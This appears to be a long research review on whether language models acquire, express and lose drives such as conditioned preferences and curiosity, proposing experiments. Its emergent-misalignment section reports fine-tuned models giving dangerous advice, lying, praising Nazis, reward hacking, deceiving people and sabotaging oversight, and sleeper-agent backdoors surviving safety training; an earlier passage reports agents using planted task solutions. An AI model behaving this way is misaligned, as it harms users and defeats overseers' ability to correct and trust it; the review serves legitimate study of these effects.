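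Some large language models now combine standard attention with linear layers. The linear layers in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear correct errors, while those in MiniMax-01 don't. Qiao predicts that such differences will affect how readily a model gives up an old association, but has not tested this in full-sized models.

### Conditioning in full language models

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 full language models for conditioned behaviour. Each of its 100 conditioning tests had three parts. In one test, a user repeatedly asks the assistant to run diagnostics, and each time the assistant uses a tool called analyzer_v1, which fails. The same tool works when the user asks for a status check. The conversation then turns to the weather and how to install Python. Finally, the user asks for diagnostics on another server. The model passes if its first action is to choose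 a different tool or give a warning.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, passed 69.7% of these tests. GPT-5 passed 64.0%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 41.7% and Qwen-2.5-7B passed 35.7%. Five doctoral students in computer science passed them all. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The models averaged 75.0% on tasks that required adopting a preference, such as using a certain directory, and 17.6% on tasks that required suppressing a behaviour. They scored only 4% on learning to avoid jargon that had confused a user. Qin and colleagues conclude that models respond better to positive reinforcement than to negative. This fits the finding that low rewards barely stopped Qwen-3.5-9B from repeating its failures. But some preference tasks also taught through failure, for example by having one type of file cause errors, so models may simply be better at switching to an alternative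 than at suppressing a habit from training.

The researchers also gave the models an external memory containing the exact link between cue and outcome. Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 35.7% to 76%, so its main difficulty had been picking out the link from the conversation. DeepSeek-R1's score barely changed, at 70%. Its remaining failures suggest that having a link available is not enough to make a model act on it.

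These tests show that many models can adjust to a bad outcome without being told to, but they are weaker evidence of conditioning in the animal sense. The failures remain in the context, so a model can infer from them that the tool will break again. The conditioning tests also had no comparison conversation in which the tool had worked, so some models may have passed because they tend to give warnings anyway. And the researchers never repaired the tool to see whether the avoidance would fade.

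### An expected outcome and a wanted one

Associations like these are not yet drives, because the outcomes in Qiao's networks were patterns of numbers that were neither good nor bad for the network. Training rewarded accurate recall whatever the outcome, so a network would have learned the same way if the pattern had stood for an electric shock.

Such associations could still form part of a drive. The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever had already learned which taste it predicted, and their bodily state then gave that taste a new value. An attention layer can similarly store what follows a cue, but a drive would also need something that gives the outcome a value and turns that value into action. The diagnostics test comes closer to this, because the model acts on what it has learned. But it may avoid the broken tool as a way of following instructions, because the user wants a working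 one.

Two experiments would settle most of the disagreement about reward. The first would run the same models on the same ScienceWorld tasks, giving a reward for each action in some runs and a single total in others. Researchers would then shuffle the rewards among the actions in an attempt, or the totals among the attempts in a set, changing only which action or attempt each number is attached to. If shuffling hurt performance only when each action had its own reward, the two groups' results would be compatible. The second experiment would repeat the task of reconstructing unseen abstracts with shuffled scores. If the model improved just as much as with the true scores, the best evidence for learning from reward in the context would no longer support that claim.

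Extinction needs its own test, which could again use two meaningless symbols, one of them leading to a shorter piece of tedious work. Once the model favoured that symbol, the researchers would copy the whole context into several fresh sessions. The symbol would still lead to shorter work in one session but not in another, and in a third the model would do unrelated tasks for the same number of rounds. If the preference faded only in the session where the symbol no longer led to shorter work, that would be extinction rather than interference. A devaluation test on the same symbols could then show whether the model had learned only an association or whether its choices also depended on how much work it had to do.

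## Whether curiosity can exist where weights do not change

Curiosity is the hardest drive to attribute to a network whose weights are frozen. A hungry rat that works for food gets its reward even if it learns nothing from eating, but in much of the research on curious machines, the reward is the learning itself. If freezing the weights stops a network from learning, it seems to remove both the reward and any reason to seek it.

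### Surprise, learning progress and information gain

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to make artificial agents curious by giving them an intrinsic reward, which comes from the agent's own predictions and not from success at a task. They mostly use one of three definitions. Suppose an agent gives an observation the probability p_before just before seeing it, and would give the same observation the probability p_after once it has learned from it. Then

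surprise = −log p_before

learning progress = log p_after − log p_before

Bayesian information gain measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved. If the agent is choosing between hypotheses h about how its environment works,

information gain = Σ P_after(h) × log [P_after(h) / P_before(h)]

where P_before(h) and P_after(h) are its confidence in each hypothesis before and after the observation. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, treat information gain as the ideal, because maximising it reduces uncertainty about the environment as fast as possible. It is also the hardest of the three to calculate, since the agent needs an explicit list of hypotheses.

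### A screen of noise and a puzzle

Suppose an agent can look at a screen or press a button on a box. The screen shows one of 16 patterns at random, and the agent knows that they are equally likely. The button lights a lamp either red or green. One colour comes up nine times out of ten, and at first the agent has no idea which.

The lamp comes up red. The agent's confidence that the box favours red rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability it gives to red rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the rewards are:

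| Observation | Surprise | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern on the screen | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| First red light | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Second red light | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Red light after many presses | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises surprise will watch the screen forever, because it can never learn to predict the next pattern and each one yields 4 bits of surprise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent that maximises learning progress or information gain will instead press the button until it has learned which colour the box produces most often, then stop.

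*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested agents exploring the positions and speeds of a simulated car. In one version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Agents rewarded for a form of prediction error visited 91% of the possible states without this noise and 13% with it. Agents rewarded for learning progress visited 77% without it and 67% with it. Rewarding learning progress therefore made agents less vulnerable to noise, although four of the six other methods explored more than it did when there was no noise.

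### Why a frozen network seems unable to be curious

An agent that could not learn at all would give red a probability of 0.5 after every press. Its learning progress and information gain would always be 0. It might still press new buttons because earlier training had rewarded it for doing so, but that would be an exploratory habit.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language model agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. They set four requirements for a curious agent:

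1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve because of what it observes during the task.
3. It chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context in which it happened.

An agent that explores without a given subject must also decide for itself what to investigate.

But a frozen language model still updates its predictions as its context grows. Nothing in the table requires the weights to change. A network that reads "red" in its context could move its prediction from 0.5 to 0.82, much as the agent in an earlier section kept its estimate of reward in its activity. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that learning in the context can meet their first two requirements, but argue that it does not meet the other two by itself, because the model's actions don't depend on where it expects to learn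 and because what it learns is lost when the context ends.

The fourth requirement seems too strong for a test of expression. Someone with severe amnesia who opens a box to see what is inside is curious about the box, even if they forget it by evening. The third requirement matters more, but frozen weights don't prevent a network from meeting it, because earlier training could have taught the network to choose informative actions. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that WorldLLM, a system that stores hypotheses as text and uses its prediction errors to choose actions, meets all four requirements without changing the language model's weights.

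### Curiosity rewards from a frozen predictor

Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether a frozen network's predictions could train another network to explore:

1. They trained a transformer to predict the next observation in many related environments, using random actions, and then froze it.
2. A separate policy network chose actions in environments of the same kind.
3. The frozen transformer's predictions determined the reward for what the policy observed.
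4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy's weights to increase this reward. The curious policies received no reward for completing a task.

They tried surprise, learning progress and a new reward that measures how much an observation helps to predict everything after it:

summed reward = Σ [log p(later observation | full history) − log p(later observation | history with this observation hidden)]

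The sum covers all later observations in the episode. In the lamp example, the first press would earn an average of 0.32 bits if only one more press followed. With more presses, the average would approach the information gain of 0.53 bits.

The impossibility theorem covers environments in which the next state depends on both the present state and chance. For any reward calculated from a finite number of the frozen model's predictions, the average reward differs from the true information gain in at least one such environment. Surprise differs from information gain because it also counts noise. The summed reward differs because one state can help predict the next without revealing anything new about how the environment works. For example, someone who knows a building's layout perfectly but wanders through it at random learns nothing about the layout from arriving in the kitchen, but can now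 better guess the next room.

Learning progress has a different problem in these environments. To calculate it, the model would have to predict a step again using what it had learned from the result, but it ordinarily predicts only forward from the latest state. None of this rules out curiosity, because a slightly wrong reward can still produce a good explorer.

The positive result covers settings in which each outcome depends on the action and some hidden fact, but not on the state left by the previous action. The lamp and a series of separate laboratory tests are examples. In these settings, the summed reward on average never exceeds the information gain, and approaches it as the episode gets longer. Learning progress is on average never lower than the information gain. For the first red light, the two were 0.71 and 0.53 bits, respectively.

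All three experiments used settings of this kind:

- **An unknown function.** The policy chose where to measure a function on a board of 64 tiles. Half the tiles added heavy noise to the measurement and half added almost none.
- **Mastermind.** It had eight guesses to find out about a code of seven pegs in six colours, one of 279,936 possibilities. In a noisy version, one colour in each episode was replaced at random before the guess was scored.
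- **Alchemy.** It combined stones and potions to discover the rules that governed them. In a noisy version, one type of stone gave random results.

A policy trained on surprise did about as well at Mastermind as one trained directly on the game when there was no noise, but with noise, policies trained on surprise did worse than random choice in all three experiments. On the unknown function, the policy's measurements became less useful during training even as its reward rose. Policies trained on learning progress or the summed reward still performed well under noise. On the unknown function, they matched a policy trained directly to make the final predictions accurate.

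### What is left when the policy is frozen

The predictor's weights stayed fixed in these experiments, but the policy's weights changed throughout its training. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore showed that a frozen network can supply a reward for curiosity, but they did not show that it can acquire curiosity from that reward.

A policy frozen after training would keep only the disposition that training left, like Lambert's thermostat. It could not use the summed reward to guide its exploration, because nobody can calculate that reward until the episode ends. But it reads its earlier observations, so it can choose differently as it learns more about its environment.

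Whether that disposition is more than a habit depends on the task. The noisy tiles were in the same places in every episode, so a policy could have done well on the function by always choosing the quiet ones. In the noisy games, the unreliable colour or stone changed between episodes and the policy was not told which it was, so a simple habit of avoiding one option is less likely. A fixed list of well-chosen Mastermind guesses might still beat random guessing. Comparing the policy with such a list would show how much the policy uses the answers to its earlier guesses.

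A policy with frozen weights would be expressing curiosity if it kept choosing informative actions until it had worked out the answer, and then stopped. It could do so only for a limited time. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that the context has a fixed size and that predictions improve less and less as it fills. They also warn that large general models often make poorly calibrated predictions, so a result from small networks trained for the purpose may not carry over to a language model.

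### Curiosity in agents that keep learning

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic drives in agents that kept learning as they explored. Each agent had a world model, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. Some drives rewarded prediction error or uncertainty, some rewarded visits to rarely seen states, and others rewarded control over outcomes. Curiosity was the strongest of these families overall, but no drive was best in every environment.

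One environment was Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The agents explored for five million steps, guided only by their intrinsic drive, and then practised for the game's own rewards for 500,000 steps. The best result came from a drive called Never Give Up, which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's whole life. Agents with this drive scored 15.8, while agents that practised without exploring first scored 5.9. Without the exploration, an agent needed about 3.1 million steps of practice to reach 15.8.

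Exploration helped because the agents kept their improved world model and recorded experience. An agent with frozen weights and no stored notes could express curiosity but would not gain this lasting benefit.

### Do language models seek information?

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let 175 people and five models choose which of six potions to try to brew. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each prompt included their earlier choices and results. After 144 free choices, a surprise test covered all six potions. People brewed the right potion 40% of the time while learning and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free choices but much worse in the test, because they kept making potions they already knew how to make. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more widely and had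 near-perfect test scores. Its exploration is the best sign of curiosity in the study, though a model may also explore because it learned from its training text that players of such games should.

Models often ignore information that would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In 97.5% of its attempts at AppWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, gpt-oss-120b read that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used that command in only 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solutions in 79% to 81% of attempts and used them in 37% to 50%. Training against cheating may partly explain why agents ignored the solutions, so these results are weaker evidence about curiosity than they first appear. Having gpt-oss-120b reason more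 before acting raised its use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37% without changing its weights.

Other models ask for information even when asking lowers their score. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), seven models could answer questions themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point. The highest penalty for consulting the expert was at least 1.5 points, so a model scored higher with its own wrong answer than with the expert's correct one. At that penalty, the models still consulted the expert between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time.

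This resembles a devaluation test for information, and the models' persistence looks like habit. But all seven asked more often when they were less confident, so the habit was not completely fixed. They may also have failed to work out how asking would affect their scores. In a separate numerical task, they picked the higher-scoring action 58.5% to 69% of the time when given only the accuracies and penalties, and 83.4% to 99.7% of the time when given the two expected scores.

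### Telling curiosity from curious text

Curious wording is much weaker evidence than these choices, because a model could learn to ask thoughtful questions without caring about the answers. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, used fine-tuning to narrow by up to 50% the gap between how models and people express curiosity. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) also measures the curiosity that models express in conversation. Even well-chosen questions may not come from the model's own preferences. In *The Curious Language Model* (2025), a separate search procedure selects the queries by weighing expected information gain against cost.

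A frozen language model can in principle express curiosity within one context, because it can learn there and its training may have taught it to seek out what it can learn. These experiments do not yet show that any general language model does so. Amayuelas and colleagues recommend the verdict "not demonstrated" for untested systems whose inner workings are hidden.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, provide a design for such a test. They had 382 people make 250 choices among four families of cartoon monsters and guess which of two foods each monster liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth chose its food at random. People who were free to choose as they liked spent 23% of their time on the random family. Those told to learn as much as possible for a later test spent 37% on it, presumably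 because they mistook it for a hard problem. Total time spent on random material is therefore a poor measure of curiosity. Statistical models that included learning progress best fit people's choices.

Researchers could give a frozen language model the same choices with new rules and no instruction to learn. They could record the probabilities it gave to the two foods and calculate its learning progress for each family. The prompt would call the random family mysterious and a learnable one ordinary in half the sessions, and swap the labels in the other half. A model imitating curious text would tend to choose the family labeled mysterious, while a model seeking information would choose the family where its predictions were improving, whatever the label.

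A curious model should also move on once it has mastered a family. A model that only likes being right would stay, as GPT-5 did with the potions it had solved. As a final check, the researchers could put one family's rule in the context before the model had learned it. If the model then stopped exploring that family but kept exploring the other learnable ones, its choices would depend on what it still had to find out.

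## What experiments that change the weights show about acquiring and losing drives

Fine-tuning can give a language model tendencies that its training examples never contained. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe how some of them discovered this in 2025 after training GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code that nobody had asked for, without warning the user. The trained model gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

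If continued training lets researchers watch a drive form and fade, they are most likely to see it in these experiments, because the tendency has a known starting point and appears in situations that the training never covered.

### Training on bad advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice has the same effect as training on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They trained each copy of GPT-4o on one set of answers and tested it on 44 prompts, most about other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers did not behave like this.

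In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reward instead of examples. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. Broad misalignment grew as training continued, more so in a version of the model without safety training. This result is more useful than the first for studying drives, because a reward is a single number and gives the model no bad character to copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward may have activated a way of behaving that the model already represented.

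Later work has reproduced the spread at similar or higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, trained respectively on harmful medical, financial and sports material. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside the field it was trained on, eight times per prompt, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers, respectively, were misaligned.

Anthropic studied a more realistic case, called reward hacking, in which models learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. Dubiński and colleagues report that these models also became misaligned more broadly. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. How far a tendency spreads evidently depends on the behaviour and the model.

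A tendency that affects so many situations is more than a fixed response to one cue. But most of these tests consist only of questions and give the model no outcome to work for, so they can't show whether it wants harm to happen or has learned to write like someone who does.

### When the tendency appears

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' errors on their narrow training data with their answers elsewhere. In most cases, misalignment rose gradually as the training loss fell, with no single step at which it began. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, but found no clear case of a run that learned the advice equally well while becoming less broadly misaligned.

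The proportion of bad examples matters too. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only at 75% for code. They also tracked a pattern of activity they call the "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. This activity rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the model still passed the behavioural test. Each proportion was tested in a separate training run, so the results don't show the order of events within a single run. Still, a researcher who dates a drive from when it first appears in behaviour may be dating it too late.

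### The same behaviour under a different instruction

In one version of the insecure-code data, the user asked for vulnerable code to teach a class, and the assistant's answers stayed the same. GPT-4.1 trained on this version gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. What a model learns from a behaviour therefore depends partly on the reason given for it in the context.

Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. In one demonstration from Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), training favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model later kept almost all of the playfulness and hardly any of the brevity.

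A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a policy has a weight θ of −2.20 for a trait, so it shows the trait 10% of the time. An inoculation prompt adds 4.39, which raises the rate to 90%. Training continues until the policy shows the trait 95% of the time under training conditions, which requires a total of 2.94.

| Training | What has to change | Trait afterwards, no prompt | Trait afterwards, with prompt |
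|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | θ rises by 5.14 | 95% | Over 99% |
| With the prompt | θ and the prompt's weight rise by 0.37 each | 14% | 95% |

The prompt already brings out most of the trait, so training changes the model's general tendency only a little. This fits a finding by Wichers and colleagues, cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), that prompts that bring out the trait more strongly also inoculate better.

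The calculation also predicts that the trait will return with the prompt, and it does. In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025), models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious behaved well by default, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts in the unusual format used in training. With inoculation, the rate fell to 1% or less in most training runs, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised it to nearly 100%.

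Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in some runs. This should not have happened if the prompt had only given the model a harmless reason for its behaviour, so the model seems to have tied the behaviour partly to the prompt's wording.

Training a model on its own answers weakens the link between an inoculation prompt and misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When tested on unrelated questions with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. Under the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 6.3% misaligned answers after training on another model's final answers alone, and 3.1%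 when the data also included that model's reasoning.

Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced broad misalignment by 75% to 90% by using inoculation in reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence that the same reward can produce different tendencies under different instructions. It is weaker evidence that the reward produces different motivations, because a model could have acquired the same motivation in both cases and learned to act on it only when the inoculation prompt is present.

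### Removing a trained tendency

Emergent misalignment can disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 small steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code, so the health advice had suppressed the general misalignment without fully undoing the effects of the insecure code.

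Dubiński and colleagues ran something close to a test for renewal, the return of an extinguished response in its original setting. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterward, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the original training, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher. That rate was still only 0.41%, so little of the misaligned behavior returned.

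Mixing the two kinds of data from the start produced a much larger effect. When 20% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 22.3% under the coding prompt. Another model, trained on poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes for everything else, gave no misaligned answers about a boring road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about a boring fishing trip were misaligned. These models had never been generally misaligned, so there was no general misalignment to extinguish. They learned from the start to behave differently in different settings, which animal researchers call discrimination.

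Anthropic's reward-hacking models are a better example of a tendency that survived attempts to remove it. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on conversations eliminated misalignment in conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks. They also cite the "sleeper agents" of 2024, whose harmful response to a trigger survived supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Researchers had planted that behaviour, so its survival shows that persistence is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

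He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured how easily further training brings a tendency back. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers were misaligned, removed the tendency in three ways, and trained it on insecure code again:

| Method of removal | Misaligned right after removal | After 18,000 more insecure examples |
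|---|---|---|
| Examples of safe answers | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Reward for safe answers | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| Reward for recovering from partly written bad answers as well | 1.02% | Under 2% |

The last method starts some attempts partway through an old bad answer and rewards the model for finishing well. Its effect seems to last because the model practises recovering from a bad answer as well as avoiding one. Even with the weakest method, the rate after retraining was only half its original level, so removal had also made the model harder to retrain.

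He et al. also trained a GPT-OSS-20B model that cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. Training on examples of honest answers cut the cheating from 70.3% to 5.9%. It then rose to 11.1% after training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems, with no new examples of cheating. The model may have been drifting back towards its ordinary behaviour rather than spontaneously returning to the trained cheating, because the original model had followed the hint 26.1% of the time.

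### Faster relearning in a small network

When a learned behaviour has disappeared, relearning it faster than the first time, an effect called savings, can reveal that a trace of it remains. The simplest case is a single association between a cue and an outcome. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) simulated one in a small recurrent network whose connections changed with experience. The network's expectation that the outcome would follow the cue was a number E between 0 and 1. The surprise was 1 − E when the outcome came, which strengthened the association, and −E when it didn't, which weakened it.

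After the network had learned to expect an outcome after a cue, Vafidis and Rangel presented the cue alone until the expectation had almost vanished. When the outcome returned, the network learned it faster than it learned a new outcome for the same cue, because its neurons still responded slightly to the cue. In their discussion, however, they write that the model erases what it learned and so does not relearn faster. Both statements could be true if relearning is faster only when extinction is incomplete.

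Longer training can also remove savings (faster relearning) in networks that learn language-like rules. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and were then trained on data that lacked some of its rules. The networks soon stopped following those rules, but at first they could relearn most of them much faster than an untrained network could learn them. After much longer training, the networks lost their internal representations of the rules and most of this advantage. They relearned some rules more slowly than an untrained network learned them.

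### Savings in language models

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) tested whether emergent misalignment shows savings, meaning faster relearning after an apparent loss. The researchers trained three small models on misaligned answers, then on harmless ones until their scores returned to the starting level, and then retrained them on the misaligned answers. The longer the first round of training, the faster the tendency returned. The same happened with safe behaviour and with positive or negative film reviews. For misalignment, scores after the harmless training could still differ from the starting level by up to three percentage points, so small differences before retraining may explain some of the effect.

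Their theory offers an explanation. In its simplest form, for an answer of a single token,

change in S ≈ η × S(1 − S) × Σ (q⁺ − q⁻)(p − π)

where S is the probability of showing the tendency, η is the learning rate, and the sum covers all possible answers. π is the model's probability for each answer and p is its share of the training data. q⁺ gives the probabilities among answers that show the tendency, and q⁻ among those that don't.

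Suppose answers A and B show the tendency, C doesn't, and the training data contain only A. Two models both show the tendency 10% of the time:

| Model | A | B | C | Value of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on A | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1.35 |
| Trained on A, then returned to 10% | 9% | 1% | 90% | 1.72 |

The second model learns 27% faster, although the two were indistinguishable on a behavioural test. It has kept a leaning towards one particular answer. This faster learning could come from remembered wording as easily as from a drive.

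Savings also occur when a model relearns facts, so they don't by themselves show that it had a drive. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts and then trained it on about 3,000 others until it had partly forgotten the first set. The model needed about 18% fewer updates to relearn a fact than to learn one it had never seen.

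Training a model towards one preference can speed up its learning of the opposite one. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) compared a Llama-2-7B model trained to favour certain statements with its base model. When researchers trained both on reversed labels, the loss fell faster in the model with earlier preference training. That model had presumably already learned to tell the two kinds of statement apart, which helps in learning either preference. A savings test for a drive therefore needs a comparison copy that has learned the opposite preference.

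### Drive, habit, skill or self-image

Changing a model's weights can alter several things at once. Training on insecure code can teach a model a skill (a coding style), a habit (a reflex that coding prompts set off), or a general drive to cause harm. It can also change how the model represents its own character.

The evidence for a changed self-image is fairly strong. When Wang and colleagues increased the toxic persona feature in an ordinary GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and reducing the feature in misaligned copies suppressed the misalignment. Some of the o3-mini models rewarded for bad answers also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. A model that has taken on a villain's character may give harmful advice because the character would. As with other trained characters, this is a drive only if the model keeps pursuing harm in that role and doesn't just talk about it.

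An intervention on self-image can also hide a tendency without removing it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to defend it against misalignment, but a prompt like those in inoculation training made the tendency increase again. They tested only one strength of the edit, but the result supports their call for tests that distinguish removal from suppression.

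Different tests can distinguish these possibilities. Asking the model to produce the behaviour measures its skill. Giving it a different persona shows how much the tendency depends on the character. Outcome devaluation distinguishes a drive from a habit, but none of the emergent misalignment studies described here includes it.

### A proposed experiment

The following proposed experiment combines methods from the studies above. A language model does repair jobs in a simulated building that has blue, amber and green lamps. Each job comes with a new wiring diagram, and the model must finish by lighting one lamp, which can be any of the three. Because the wiring changes every time, the model can't light the blue lamp by pressing the same switch out of habit.

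Before training, the researchers check that the model can light any lamp on request and has no strong favourite. They then reward an arbitrary outcome. Lighting the blue or amber lamp earns 1 point and green earns nothing, but blue and amber take an extra step that subtracts 0.3 points. The prompt never mentions a preferred colour.

1. **Acquisition.** The building is a lighthouse. One group of copies has frozen weights and sees its past choices and scores in the context. In a second group, a program updates a small adapter after every job. In a third, the researchers fine-tune the whole model between batches of jobs.
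2. **Frozen test.** The researchers freeze all the weights, clear the context and stop showing scores. They give each copy new jobs and record which lamps it lights.
3. **Devaluation.** They make the amber lamp less attractive by subtracting the preference vector, as in the test proposed earlier for crossword clues, and check the result with a direct choice between colours.
4. **Extinction.** The building becomes a warehouse and learning resumes by the same route as before, but no lamp earns points. Another set of copies goes on earning them there, to show how much preference fades through forgetting alone.
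5. **Renewal.** The researchers freeze the copies and test them in the warehouse, the lighthouse and a building they have never seen. Copies that never earned points for a colour take the same tests.
6. **Savings.** Blue and amber earn points again in the warehouse. The researchers count the jobs each copy needs before it reliably lights those lamps. They compare it with copies that never learned the preference and copies that learned to prefer green, all starting from about the same level.

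The small penalty matters in the fourth step because without it, training would not weaken the preference on average. If every choice earned 0 and the policy lit a blue or amber lamp 90% of the time, a fixed baseline above 0 would make each such choice slightly less likely the next time. Each green choice would change the weight nine times as much in the opposite direction, but green comes up one-ninth as often, so the average change would be zero. With the penalty, blue and amber earn −0.3 and green earns 0, so the average update weakens the preference. An animal pressing a lever that no longer delivers a reward faces a similar penalty, the effort of pressing.

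### The yoked control

Each rewarded copy has a yoked partner, which receives the same lamp points as that copy whatever the partner lights, but is penalised for its own extra steps. Only the rewarded copy can influence its points by choosing a colour.

The policy from the first section shows what this control should do. It chose metaphors half the time, and a reward of 100 after that choice raised its weight by 0.25. The same reward after it chooses sorting lowers the weight by 0.25. When the reward doesn't depend on the choice, these changes cancel out on average.

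The updates don't cancel out in every copy. After 16 of them, the weight would typically drift by nearly 1, enough to move the probability from 0.5 to about 0.7 or 0.3. A single yoked copy could therefore develop a strong preference by chance, so the experiment needs many pairs. It also needs copies that repeat the rewarded copies' choices without receiving any points, to control for the effect of repetition.

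Zhou used a related design to study how models relearn facts. One version of the model learned the correct fact, a second saw the same names and answers but never the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer. Only the first relearned the correct fact unusually fast, so familiarity with the words alone can't explain the speed. However, these versions differed in what they read, whereas a yoked control for a drive has to differ from the model it is compared with in what its actions cause.

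### What each view predicts

| Stage | Motivation needs a system that reward can teach | Motivation shows without reward | The context is a live channel | Acquisition needs changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | A desire can form wherever reward still teaches; whether the context counts is in dispute | Any route may do | Scores in the context are enough to create a preference that yoked copies lack | Only updated or fine-tuned copies acquire a lasting preference |
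| Frozen test, empty context | A surviving preference is a remnant, or a drive because of its history | A surviving preference may be a drive | The preference from the context is gone, and returns with the record | The preference survives only where weights changed |
| Amber loses its appeal | A shift away from amber is not enough for desire if the system can no longer learn | A drive shows as fewer amber choices from the first job | Copies that still have their record shift too | Updated or fine-tuned copies can shift |
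| Points stop, learning continues | Fading shows that reward still teaches | Fading is evidence about learning more than wanting | The preference fades within one context | A lasting loss requires a change in the weights |
| Renewal and savings | Either may occur, but neither is enough for desire | Renewal in a frozen copy would suggest that a drive had survived | Neither survives an empty context | Both are possible, because traces can stay in the weights |

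The yoked copies can test the disagreement between the third and fourth views about acquiring drives. If copies with true scores in their context prefer blue and amber no more than their partners do, the third view fails for that model. This is a real possibility, because changing the rewards barely affected what Kwon and colleagues' models learned. If the true scores do make a difference, supporters of the fourth view can still argue that the preference is too short-lived to be a drive, but they would then be arguing about how long a drive must last.

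The first two views predict much the same behaviour but differ on what to call it. The researchers could test them by running the devaluation step on two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one with frozen weights and one that can keep learning. Only the first few choices should count, before weight updates can change how the learning copy responds to amber. If both copies avoid amber equally, the capacity to learn adds nothing to the behaviour, and the frozen copy could be said to lack a drive only by definition. If neither copy avoids amber, even though the direct choice confirms that it has lost its appeal and the model can still identify which switches light it, fine-tuning has probably produced a habit of lighting certain colours.
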